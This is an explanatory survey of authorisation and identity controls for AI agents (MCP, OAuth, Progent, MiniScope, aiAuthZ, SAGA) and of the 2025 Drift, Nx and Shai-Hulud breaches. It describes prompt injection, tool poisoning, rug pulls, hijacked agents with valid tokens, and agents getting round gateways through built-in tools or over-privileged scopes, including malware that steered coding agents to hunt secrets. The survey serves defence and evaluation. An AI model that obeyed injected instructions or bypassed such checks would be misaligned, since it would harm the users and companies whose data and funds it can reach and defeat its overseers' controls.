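Many agents reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A company puts a program called an MCP server in front of a system such as its ledger. The server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, and the agent's software sends the request to the server, which carries it out.

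The first version of MCP had no authentication. According to South, its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth's security practices. When an agent first connects, its user logs in and approves the access, and the agent receives a code that it exchanges for a token. Before the login, the agent's software creates a random secret and sends the authorisation server a hash of it. The software must then send the secret with the code to get the token, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.

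This procedure covers only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. The server still needs a credential for the ledger, and as of October 2025 South found that the method was often custom-built. If the server uses one powerful key for everyone, the ledger can't tell a request for Priya from one for the finance director. The server could then become a confused deputy, because a clerk's agent might get it to fetch records that only the director may see. Token exchange would solve this if the server traded each user's token for one that the ledger accepts.

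MCP also made it easy for unknown programs to connect through dynamic client registration, which let any program register itself with a server and receive an identifier without a link to an accountable developer or company. An attacker could register thousands of times to overload the service. One proposed alternative uses a web address as the program's identifier, and the server reads a description of the program from that address. This shows who controls the address but not which copy of the program is calling, so South considers it insufficient as a workload identity.

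Zhou and Zhang add that MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, standardise only broad permissions. A permission to create drafts might cover every supplier and any amount, so the company has to enforce finer limits in the ledger or in the MCP server.

### Signed tool definitions

OAuth lets an MCP server check the agent but doesn't help the agent check the tool. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes two attacks that exploit this. In the first, which the paper calls tool poisoning, an attacker publishes a copy of a trusted tool with the same name, description and claimed maker. The user or the model may pick the wrong one, and the copy sends every document it processes to the attacker. In the second, known as a rug pull, a tool behaves well until people have approved it and then changes. The paper's example is a wallpaper program that later searches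 the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds.

ETDI applies the idea of signed updates to tool definitions. The provider signs the tool's name, description, inputs, version number and required permissions. The agent's software checks the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores a hash of the approved definition. If the definition changes, the software asks for approval again. An impostor can't produce the real provider's signature, so the first attack fails as long as the software has the right public key.

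The defence against rug pulls is weaker than Bhatt and colleagues suggest. The signature covers only the tool's definition, not its code, which runs on the provider's server. They propose including in the definition a hash of the server's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. But the wallpaper program could start uploading documents without changing its interface, and the signed definition would still match. To prevent that, the user's computer would have to deny the program access to the documents folder.

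When a provider offers an older version, ETDI's sample procedure also logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy. The Update Framework's client rejects older metadata.

Bhatt and colleagues extended the design with rules about sequences of tools. A policy could stop a tool with few permissions from calling one with more, or limit how many tools can call one another in a chain. They published code to show that the design is feasible but reported no attack tests or measurements of delay. They expect each policy check to slow the agent down and acknowledge that users may struggle to understand the policies they approve.

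### SAGA and contact between agents

A tool usually has one owner and a fixed list of functions. Another company's agent is less predictable, and its owner may want to decide who can contact it. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system for this, while few earlier proposals had been built and tested. Users register themselves and their agents with a central service called the Provider. Each user writes a contact policy listing which agents may contact theirs and how often.

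Suppose Northgate Paper's billing agent wants to ask the invoice agent about a late payment:

1. The billing agent asks the Provider for permission to contact the invoice agent.
2. The Provider checks the invoice agent's contact policy. If the policy allows the contact, the Provider hands over the invoice agent's address and a one-time key, and deducts one from the billing agent's allowance.
3. The two agents connect over mutual TLS and check each other's certificates.
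4. Each agent combines its own secret key with the other's public key. The mathematics of this method, called Diffie–Hellman, gives both the same result, which an eavesdropper can't compute.
5. The invoice agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and encrypts it with the shared result.
6. The billing agent attaches the token to each request. When the token runs out, it has to return to the Provider for another one-time key.

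The Provider takes no part in the conversation, so it does not have to handle every message. It controls access by limiting the supply of keys. If the policy allows B one-time keys for the billing agent and each token permits Q requests, the billing agent can make at most B × Q requests before the invoice agent's owner has to renew the allowance. With 15 keys and 10 requests per token, the limit is 150 requests.

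A contact policy can name one agent or use a pattern, such as every agent called `email_agent` at a given company. But users choose their agents' names, so an employee there could get any agent past the policy by giving it that name. The same problem arises when a company builds permissions into workload names.

### SAGA's test results

Syros and colleagues programmed eight kinds of hostile agent. SAGA stopped seven, which tried to connect without a valid certificate, without a key or token, with an expired token, with another agent's signature, with a token issued to another agent, in violation of the contact policy, or by registering copies of themselves. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA let it in until the token expired or the targeted agent's owner blocked it.

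The eighth case matters most for prompt injection. An attacker who hijacks Northgate's real billing agent through a malicious email inherits its certificate, its place in the contact policy and its current token. The 150 requests may be more than enough to extract a customer's payment history. The seven successes mainly show that the software enforces its rules correctly, since Syros and colleagues assumed that attackers could not steal a user's login or break the encryption.

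They also measured the delay, placing the two agents and the Provider on three continents and allowing 10 requests per token. All the agents completed their tasks.

| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Time SAGA added | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.3% |
| Prepare an expense report from emails | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.6% |
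| Write a blog post together | Qwen-2.5 | 364.9 seconds | 0.165 seconds | 0.05% |

The share is small mostly because language models are slow. Two agents that exchanged many quick messages would notice the delay more. Syros and colleagues model the total cost of m requests as

(r + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where r is the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, t is the time for the cryptography (about 7 milliseconds), and the last term is the number of tokens needed, rounded up. If r is 158 milliseconds, each token costs 165 milliseconds. For 100 requests with Q = 10, the agents need ten tokens and lose 1.65 seconds. With Q = 50 they lose only 0.33 seconds, but a hijacked agent with 15 keys could then make 750 requests instead of 150.

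### A compromised Provider

Syros and colleagues assumed that the Provider would follow the rules but might try to learn from the data it saw. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had worked on SAGA, dropped that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They showed that an intruder in the Provider could skip the check that a new user is a real person, so nobody could trace that user's agents to an owner. The intruder could also hand out extra one-time keys, which removes the limit of 150, or silently discard an owner's request to shut down an agent.

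Running several copies of the Provider does not solve this if the copies protect only against crashes. A common method lets a group of 2f + 1 machines survive the failure of f of them, but it assumes that the machines still running follow the protocol. Laws and colleagues built a version in which a quorum of machines must agree on every operation, so a minority that breaks the protocol can't change the result. It prevented all the attacks they considered, but its throughput for the most common requests was only about 1% of the original's.

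Laws and colleagues also built two lower-overhead versions that detect a dishonest Provider instead of preventing it from acting. One analyses the Provider's network, machine and database logs, and kept about 95% of the original speed. The other uses a few auditing agents that send test requests and check the answers, and kept about 85%. Detection comes too late for some harm, since an intruder who has copied users' passwords still has them after the company replaces the machine. They therefore suggest full protection only for the agents with the most access, and detection for the rest. For example, a company could fully protect an agent that makes payments and use auditing for a meeting scheduler.

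### Do agents need new standards?

Booth and colleagues argued for using existing standards in a concept paper that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026. They proposed a project to show how companies can apply OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE to agents. They also listed SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, and NGAC, a NIST-backed standard for detailed access rules. MCP already relies on OAuth, so companies would be extending tools they have. The project is meant to produce a practical guide with working examples. The comment period closed on 2 April 2026.

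South supports this view for an agent that uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. One login service can then identify everyone, and one team can set the rules. South also warns that if each vendor invents its own agent identity system, developers will have to connect these systems one by one, and each system will have its own weaknesses.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that better engineering alone won't fix the shortcomings of existing standards. They say that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but can't adequately manage long chains or match its permissions to what an agent can do, and that SAML, an older login standard, fails completely because it assumes a person at a browser. They conclude that designers should start again from the ways agents differ from people. For instance, an agent's owner can copy it, and it can act differently when given the same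 input.

South's paper gives examples of situations that existing standards can't yet handle. A finance chief might add an agent to a group chat, where it answers questions using the chief's access to salary data. Everyone in the chat sees the answers, including people who aren't allowed to see salaries. OAuth tokens represent one person's permission, and no common protocol limits the agent to what every member of the group is allowed to see. Another example is an agent that takes weeks to set up a new employee's accounts and keeps working long after the user who started it has logged off.

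The two sides disagree less than they seem to because they consider different situations. Booth and colleagues limit their project to agents inside an organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, for which Otsuka and colleagues find the largest gaps. The invoice agent's work for Priya stays within one company, where OAuth can already name both of them and narrow the sub-agent's access. Its dealings with Northgate's billing agent are harder because neither company can inspect the other's machines or cancel the other's tokens.

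Otsuka and colleagues point out that an identity can't guarantee what an agent will do next. That would be equally true of a credential designed from scratch, so it isn't an argument for a new one. The agent's actions need to be checked, whichever standard identifies it.

### The drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several relevant drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, so its existence doesn't show that the organisation supports it. South described these in October 2025:

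| Draft | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | A way to exchange a token from one organisation for one that another accepts, while keeping the names of the user and the program |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Access to an outside service based on an employee's company login |
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | A consent procedure that produces a token naming both user and agent |
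| Agentic Identity Schema for SCIM | A record for each agent, with an owner, that a company can delete from all its systems at once |

All four extend existing standards. The first would help with Northgate's billing agent. Northgate's authorisation server would confirm the identities of the agent and the employee using it, and the invoice company's server would issue a token under its own rules. The two companies would still have to agree in advance to trust each other's servers.

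The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with workload identity across systems. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS, an individual's draft submitted to the group, and found it more comprehensive on identity than the others. AIMS combines existing standards into one architecture, gives agents credentials with two identities, and covers an agent's life from creation to removal. As of April 2026, its security sections were still marked unfinished.

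## Checks on an agent's tool calls and network traffic, 2025 to 2026

A token that names both Priya and the invoice agent restricts the agent only if a program checks it and can refuse the request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of three common packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether each call, with its actual arguments, is authorised before running it. If a developer gives the invoice agent a payment tool without adding such a check, the agent can make any payment that the tool's key permits.

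### Why the check runs outside the agent

The check must also run where the agent can't change it. An instruction in the prompt offers little protection, because the model may follow injected text instead. A check in the agent's own program is stronger, since injected text alone can't change the code. But an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the rules, stop the check or read the keys that the program holds.

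An agent may also bypass the check without attacking it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) connected an outside gateway to two agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and its tools, but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. A company therefore has to disable the overlapping tools or close every other network path, so that the agent can reach protected resources only through the check.

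### One request and four checks

Suppose Northgate Paper emails an invoice for $1,840 and the agent calls its ledger tool to create a draft entry. A well-protected company could check this call at four points.

A tool-call policy can check a tool's name and arguments, such as `create_draft(supplier="Northgate Paper", amount=1840)`, against a rule that permits drafts only for Northgate and only up to $5,000. It can't check what the tool's code will do next, or whether the invoice was really for $1,840.

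The request then goes to a proxy that holds the ledger key. The agent has only a session token, which the ledger would reject. The proxy looks up what that session may do, swaps the token for the real key and forwards the request. The agent can still misuse the key through the proxy, which uses it for any request the session's permissions allow, whatever the agent's purpose. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, but this is true only if no other program will use the credential on the agent's behalf.

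If the ledger is an outside cloud service, the request must next pass an egress allowlist, a list of destinations the agent's machine may connect to. The software that enforces the list can read the destination but usually not the content, because TLS encrypts it. The allowlist applies even to a script the agent wrote itself, which a tool-call policy might miss. It can't stop a leak through a permitted destination, such as a mail service that delivers to anyone, and in July 2026 a permitted package proxy became a way out. In one set-up that Kodathala describes, the agent has no access to the host machine's files and runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. Kodathala ranks this set-up below keeping the keys on the gateway, because an agent that doesn't hold the keys has no secret to use if it gets round the gateway.

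Finally, the ledger applies its own authorisation. It can use records that the other three checks lack, for example to detect an invoice that somebody has already entered. But *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope permits a kind of operation, whatever values the caller supplies. A scope that allows the agent to create drafts therefore also allows a draft for the wrong supplier.

The four checks stop different attacks:

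| Injected instruction | Tool-call policy | Credential proxy | Egress allowlist | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the invoices to a stranger | Stops it if a rule limits recipients | Forwards it if the session may send mail | Allows it, since the mail service is on the list | Usually delivers it |
| Upload the invoices to a stranger's website with a script | May miss it | Plays no part | Stops it | Plays no part |
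| Send the agent's credential to a stranger by email | Stops it if a rule limits recipients | Leaves the stranger with a token that only the proxy accepts | Allows it | Rejects the session token |
| Draft $4,810 instead of $1,840 | Allows it, since the limit is $5,000 | Forwards it | Allows it | Accepts it, unless the ledger compares it with an order |

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with a policy that changes as the agent works. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

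Few companies could write rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

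These updates depend on text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore passes each one to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the present policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the update removes permissions or leaves them unchanged, and it takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance.

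Suppose the invoice agent may create drafts for Northgate up to $5,000. An update that lowers the limit to $2,000 passes. An update that also adds a second supplier needs approval, because the old policy allowed no drafts for that supplier. An injected email could cause the model to propose a new permission, but it could not make the solver classify the change as a reduction.

Developers can build Progent into the agent's program or run it as a proxy. The proxy needs no change to the agent but misses the agent's built-in tools. Building it in covers those tools, but the check then runs inside the program it should be separate from.

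### Permissions derived from a plan

MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe, starts from the agent's plan and calculates the smallest set of permissions that would let it run. It takes the list of possible permissions from each service's published OAuth scopes. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope then chooses scopes so as to

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v),

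where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it does not, on condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan.

Suppose a mail service offers a "read" scope with two operations, a "send" scope with one, and a "full" scope with five, including deletion. The invoice agent plans to read one message and answer it. MiniScope asks the user to approve "read" and "send" because together they allow three operations, while "full" allows five. If the message contains an injected instruction to delete it afterwards, the new plan needs "full", and the user sees a request for deletion rights that the job doesn't require. MiniScope also acts as the credential proxy, so an agent can't submit a harmless plan, obtain the real key and then do something else.

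Zhu and colleagues ran this calculation on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had only tools for reading, which needed permission for 32 operations, but it requested permission for 50, including changing and deleting email.

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since a scope with one operation that sends money would score lower than a scope with two that read a calendar. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest score. If two sets tie and one lets the agent read mail while the other lets it send mail, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

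### Confining the tools

A rule on tool calls covers the request that reaches a tool, but the tool is a program with its own permissions. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a way to confine MCP servers by giving each one a manifest of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. A separate program enforces the manifest and blocks everything else. The wallpaper tool in Bhatt and colleagues' example began to upload documents after users had approved it. AgentBound would prevent this if the tool's manifest did not include reading files.

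A tool that searches documents and sends reports would need access to both files and the network, so AgentBound would let a malicious version leak what it read. Someone also has to judge whether a manifest lists more permissions than the tool needs. Zhou and Zhang note that this kind of confinement covers actions that a check on tool calls may miss, but that its precision depends on how well the policy's restrictions match the objects it controls. Permission to use the network lets a tool send a false draft as well as a correct one.

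### Authorisation on a separate machine

Kodathala's aiAuthZ puts the tool-call policy and the keys on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. It also verifies who is instructing the agent. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the signature covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time. The gateway rejects messages that reuse a number or are more than five minutes old. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the rules for the user who signed it.

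This helps when several people share an agent. If a clerk writes "The finance director has approved this payment" in a group chat, the gateway still applies the clerk's permissions. It does not help when Priya asks the agent to process an email that contains an injection, because the harmful call then cites Priya's own message. In that case, only the rules on tools and arguments limit the damage.

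### Test results

Progent and aiAuthZ each report their developers' own tests. Both used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. ASB is a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent. Kodathala took another eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse live agents.

| Test | Attack success without the system | Attack success with it | Harmless tasks completed |
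|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| aiAuthZ, eight attacks on 15 models | 0% to 75%, depending on the model | 0% | Not measured |
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking tasks | 0% | 0% | Fell from 100% to 80% |

Shi and colleagues obtained Progent's figures with a simulated user who approved every request for more permissions. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero when they instead assumed a reviewer who always refused unrestricted payments and malicious addresses. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools, and a human reviewer might also approve such tools.

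Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks that adapted to the defence. One told the policy-writing model to allow all tools, another asked it to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used an automated search for effective injections. All three raised the success rate only slightly. These tests are better evidence than tests with a fixed set of attacks, though an outside team with a reason to break Progent might have found other attacks. They also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop harm through permitted calls. The 1.0% success rate therefore excludes two attacks that would probably have worked.

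Kodathala's result of zero for all 15 models is less impressive than it looks, because the rules barred the caller from the tools that the attacks required and the gateway only had to apply those rules. Kodathala acknowledges this and emphasises that the result was the same for every model, although the models' own resistance varied widely and the most expensive one attempted half of the attacks.

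The banking test was small, with 20 pairs of task and attack for each of two recent models. No attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. But if each attack had an independent 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about one time in 20, so the result doesn't show that the models are safe. The gateway's list of known payees blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which caused the fall in completed tasks. Kodathala reports no attacks adapted to aiAuthZ and no direct comparison with Progent, so nobody has yet measured how much protection a separate machine adds to good rules.

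The choice of model also affects how much a defence appears to achieve. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% in tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more of the attacks unaided, and with that model Progent lowered the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Fixed rules and a solver both add little delay. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, but that covers only the gateway's own work, not the time a request takes to travel to another machine. MiniScope increased the time an agent took by 1% to 6%. Shi and colleagues give no figure for Progent, whose extra calls to a language model probably take longer than its rule checks.

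Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope using the real permission lists of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and requests written by a language model, but they did not test it against attacks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm permissions for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

### Harm from permitted calls

The most serious objection to all of these checks is that an attacker may need only permitted calls. Progent's final policy in the to-do example lets the agent post to one Slack user but doesn't restrict the message, so an injection could fill it with false information. The invoice agent must be able to write to Northgate, and an injected paragraph might cause it to include another supplier's prices. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from MiniScope's guarantees, and Kodathala says that a series of permitted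 calls can still combine to cause harm.

Tighter rules on arguments help, but they have limits. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which derives permission for particular operations and values from the user's request. The paper reports that PAuth allowed every harmless task in AgentDojo and blocked every attack call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a request into such permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. Some arguments also can't be known in advance, such as the amount on an invoice, which Priya doesn't know until the agent has read it.

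Another response is to track where each value came from. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do this. CaMeL separates planning from data processing. Its interpreter records which values each result depends on and checks these dependencies against a policy before each tool call. Fides labels data with how far the system may trust it and who may see it, and carries these labels through the agent's work.

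Suppose an injected paragraph in Northgate's email gives a new bank account number. A rule on formats would accept the number because it looks like any other. A tracking system would record that it came from an email and could block the payment, because the policy accepts account numbers only from the company's supplier records. It could also block any message to Northgate that depended on another supplier's prices. Tracking therefore catches much of what Progent misses in the text of messages.

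The amount is harder, because it has to come from the email. Somebody must decide when a value from an untrusted source may influence an action, which is called endorsement. The company could endorse the amount automatically for a draft, but require a person to compare it with an order before payment. Restricting the form of the untrusted value is not enough. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a workflow asks a source whether a report is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". If a source with no authority to approve the release answers "yes", the workflow could send confidential data outside the organisation.

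Shi and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal design and affects how well the agent works, and that Fides needs someone to label the data sources beforehand. They report no measurements of these drawbacks. Fides also relies on trusted code around each tool to assign the labels correctly, so a mistake there could let untrusted data through an otherwise correct policy.

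Tracking can also block useful work when an ordinary task mixes trusted and untrusted data. Some newer systems are designed to reduce this problem. Prudentia has the agent plan around the restrictions from the start, and APPA lets the agent continue a blocked task in an isolated branch.

### Fixed rules and permissions chosen by a model

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an email can't create an exception to it. With hand-written rules, Shi and colleagues cut the attack success rate on ASB to zero, compared with 3.9% for model-written rules. But writing rules by hand takes expertise, and a fixed rule can fail on a legitimate case that its writer didn't foresee, such as the payment to a new payee.

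A model can adapt permissions to each request but often grants more than the request needs. Zhu and colleagues gave five models an agent's plan and the available permission scopes, and asked for the smallest sufficient set. The commercial models chose the same set as MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases, and the open models did so in 20% to 34%. On plans that used several services, the open model Qwen 3 allowed on average 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope. Requests involving several services took about 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions and 5.2 seconds when MiniScope did.

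The comparison favours MiniScope somewhat, because Zhu and colleagues scored the models against MiniScope's own answers. MiniScope also depends on a model, since the agent writes the plan. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Even the smallest set of permissions for a plan that uses such a tool would be larger than the task needs.

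In several designs, a model proposes permissions and ordinary software limits them. Progent uses a solver to check every update to the permissions, and only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo would have expanded access and so needed approval. Without any updates, the rules the model wrote from the user's request alone still reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%, so much of the benefit came from rules that no attacker could have influenced.

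*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that relies on the same timing. A model predicts which permissions a task will need before it sees any project files or tool output. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a limit on permissions for the whole task, and the agent can pass its sub-agents only permissions within that limit. If the project's files reveal a need that the model didn't predict, the agent can't meet it within that limit. This would rarely matter for the invoice agent, because its work is routine, but a programmer asking an agent to find an unknown fault would probably notice the restrictions more often.

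### Counting what remains possible

An attack success rate measures what happened during a test. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also count the unauthorised effects that the controls would have allowed. Good controls permit only effects that the user has authorised. A benchmark tries only a few of the effects that the controls permit, so the rest may include serious harm even if none of the benchmark's attacks succeeds.

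Suppose Priya authorises an agent to send one summary to one supplier, and the agent holds a token that can send mail to anyone. If the agent writes only to that supplier in 100 test runs, the test would count no violations, but every other address would remain in E. Replacing the token with one that works only for that supplier would remove almost all of the excess access and leave the test score unchanged. The shared finance key from the invoice example raises the same problem, because a test that never touches payroll can't show that payroll accepts the key.

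Permissions can also outlast the task that needed them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. In the Gmail simulation, the user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing requests because the agent already had every permission it would ask for. This user's set-up would score best on a test that counted only interruptions.

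Zhou and Zhang propose test environments that state in advance what the user has authorised, so that an agent can complete a task in any permitted way. The tester would then change conditions during the run, for example by withdrawing a permission while a request was pending or making two helpers compete for a single purchase. The results would distinguish between attempts that the controls blocked, violations that went through and legitimate actions that the controls wrongly refused. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes also measuring the burden on users, the delay, and how well the controls work with a company's existing identity system and preserve audit records. Few of these figures are available today for either Progent or aiAuthZ.

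## Stolen tokens and validly signed malware, August 2025 to mid-2026

Researchers tested Progent and aiAuthZ against attacks they had chosen in advance. Between August 2025 and June 2026, criminals attacking real companies came up against some of the older controls. They mostly stole a valid credential or took over a system authorized to publish software, so the checks worked as designed and let them through.

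### The tokens that Drift held

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, runs an AI chat agent called Drift. Customers had connected Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens. In August 2025 attackers used stolen copies of these tokens without needing to trick or even contact the agent.

Salesloft traced the theft to its GitHub account, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Attackers had access to the account from March to June 2025, when they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account, according to CyberScoop.

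Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers used the stolen tokens to query Salesforce customers' accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They counted the sales records, users and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers searched the results for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. They also used other Drift tokens to access a very small number of Google email accounts, all of which their owners had connected to Drift.

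Customers sometimes include credentials in support cases. Cloudflare (2025), a network company affected by the theft, warned that its customers might have shared access tokens in support messages. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. In the reach graph, the Drift token is the arrow to Salesforce, and each credential in a support case adds an arrow from Salesforce to another system. A company that uses workload identity has fewer long-lived keys that someone could paste into a message.

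Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Other affected companies may not have disclosed it.

### Whether other tokens would have protected Drift's customers

OAuth often issues an access token and a refresh token together. A program sends the access token with each request. That token may expire within an hour, and the program then uses the refresh token to get a new one. The attackers took both kinds from Drift, so shorter-lived access tokens alone would have done little to stop them.

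Shorter-lived refresh tokens would have helped only if the attackers couldn't return to Drift's cloud environment for new ones. Some authorisation servers issue a new refresh token at each renewal and cancel the old one. If Drift and a thief held the same token, whichever renewed second would present a cancelled token, revealing that someone had copied it. That could have exposed the theft before 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

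A key-bound token would probably have been the better protection. The attackers sent their requests from outside Drift. Of the 19 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 17 belong to Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. Salesforce would have rejected copied key-bound tokens, provided that Drift kept the private key where the attackers couldn't copy it too.

Customers could also have limited the damage without a new kind of token. Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's servers would have blocked the requests that came through Tor. Narrower permissions would have helped too, since a sales chat agent probably doesn't need to export 10,000 support cases.

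### Nx and its publishing token

Other attackers targeted the tokens that let developers release software. npm, which GitHub runs, is the largest public collection of JavaScript packages. A publishing token lets a program release new versions of a package on npm, which accepts the token from anyone who has a copy.

On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with 4.6 million downloads a week. *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) explains how they stole the publishing token through GitHub Actions. Outsiders can propose changes to an open project through pull requests, which can start jobs on the project's build service. The `pull_request_target` setting runs these jobs with the project's own permissions. The attackers exploited a flaw in an Nx job that used this setting.

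The malicious versions contained a script that ran as soon as someone installed the package. It searched the machine for credentials and, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10894*, posted them to GitHub under the victim's account. The versions stayed available for just over five hours according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), but for four hours according to the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that thousands of developer credentials leaked.

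The script also checked whether the developer had installed command-line agents built on Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, and used them to look for secrets. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call this one of the first documented supply chain attacks to use AI agents this way. The agents were confused deputies, since they followed a stranger's instructions with the developer's authority. But they added little to what the malware could reach, because it already ran with the developer's permissions. Confining the agents to one folder would have made them less useful to the malware, but it could still have read the other folders itself.

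An egress allowlist would not have been much help either. Developers need to connect to GitHub, so most lists would have allowed the upload.

### How Shai-Hulud spread

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes Shai-Hulud as a self-replicating worm that entered npm through maintainers' hijacked accounts and added install scripts to popular packages. The scripts stole npm tokens and other secrets, which gave the worm access to more packages. GitHub learned of it on 14 September 2025, removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained the known malware. A second wave followed in November.

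A simple model shows what such a worm needs. Let n be the number of packages that a stolen token can publish, d the number of machines that install each infected package before npm removes it, and q the share of those machines that hold another publishing token. Each stolen token then leads, on average, to

R = n × d × q

further stolen tokens. If a token can publish five packages, 20 machines install each one, and 2% of those machines hold a token, R is 5 × 20 × 0.02 = 2. The number of newly stolen tokens doubles with each round, so the tenth round after the first theft yields 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each token could publish only one package, R would be 0.4 and the worm would soon die out.

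These numbers are invented, and the number of people who install a package varies greatly. But each of the main defences lowers one of the three factors. Restricting a token to one package lowers n, and removing infected packages quickly lowers d. Keeping publishing tokens off developers' machines and build servers lowers q.

### Limits on publishing tokens

In its September plan, GitHub said npm would soon allow only three ways to publish. A developer could publish by hand with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a security key. A program could use a token that lasted at most seven days, and a build job could use trusted publishing, which needs no stored token.

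GitHub phased in the changes because many projects had automated their releases. In November it limited publishing tokens to 90 days but still let automated jobs skip two-factor authentication, according to its *npm security update* (2025). On 9 December npm revoked all classic tokens and began giving developers two-hour sessions when they logged in, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

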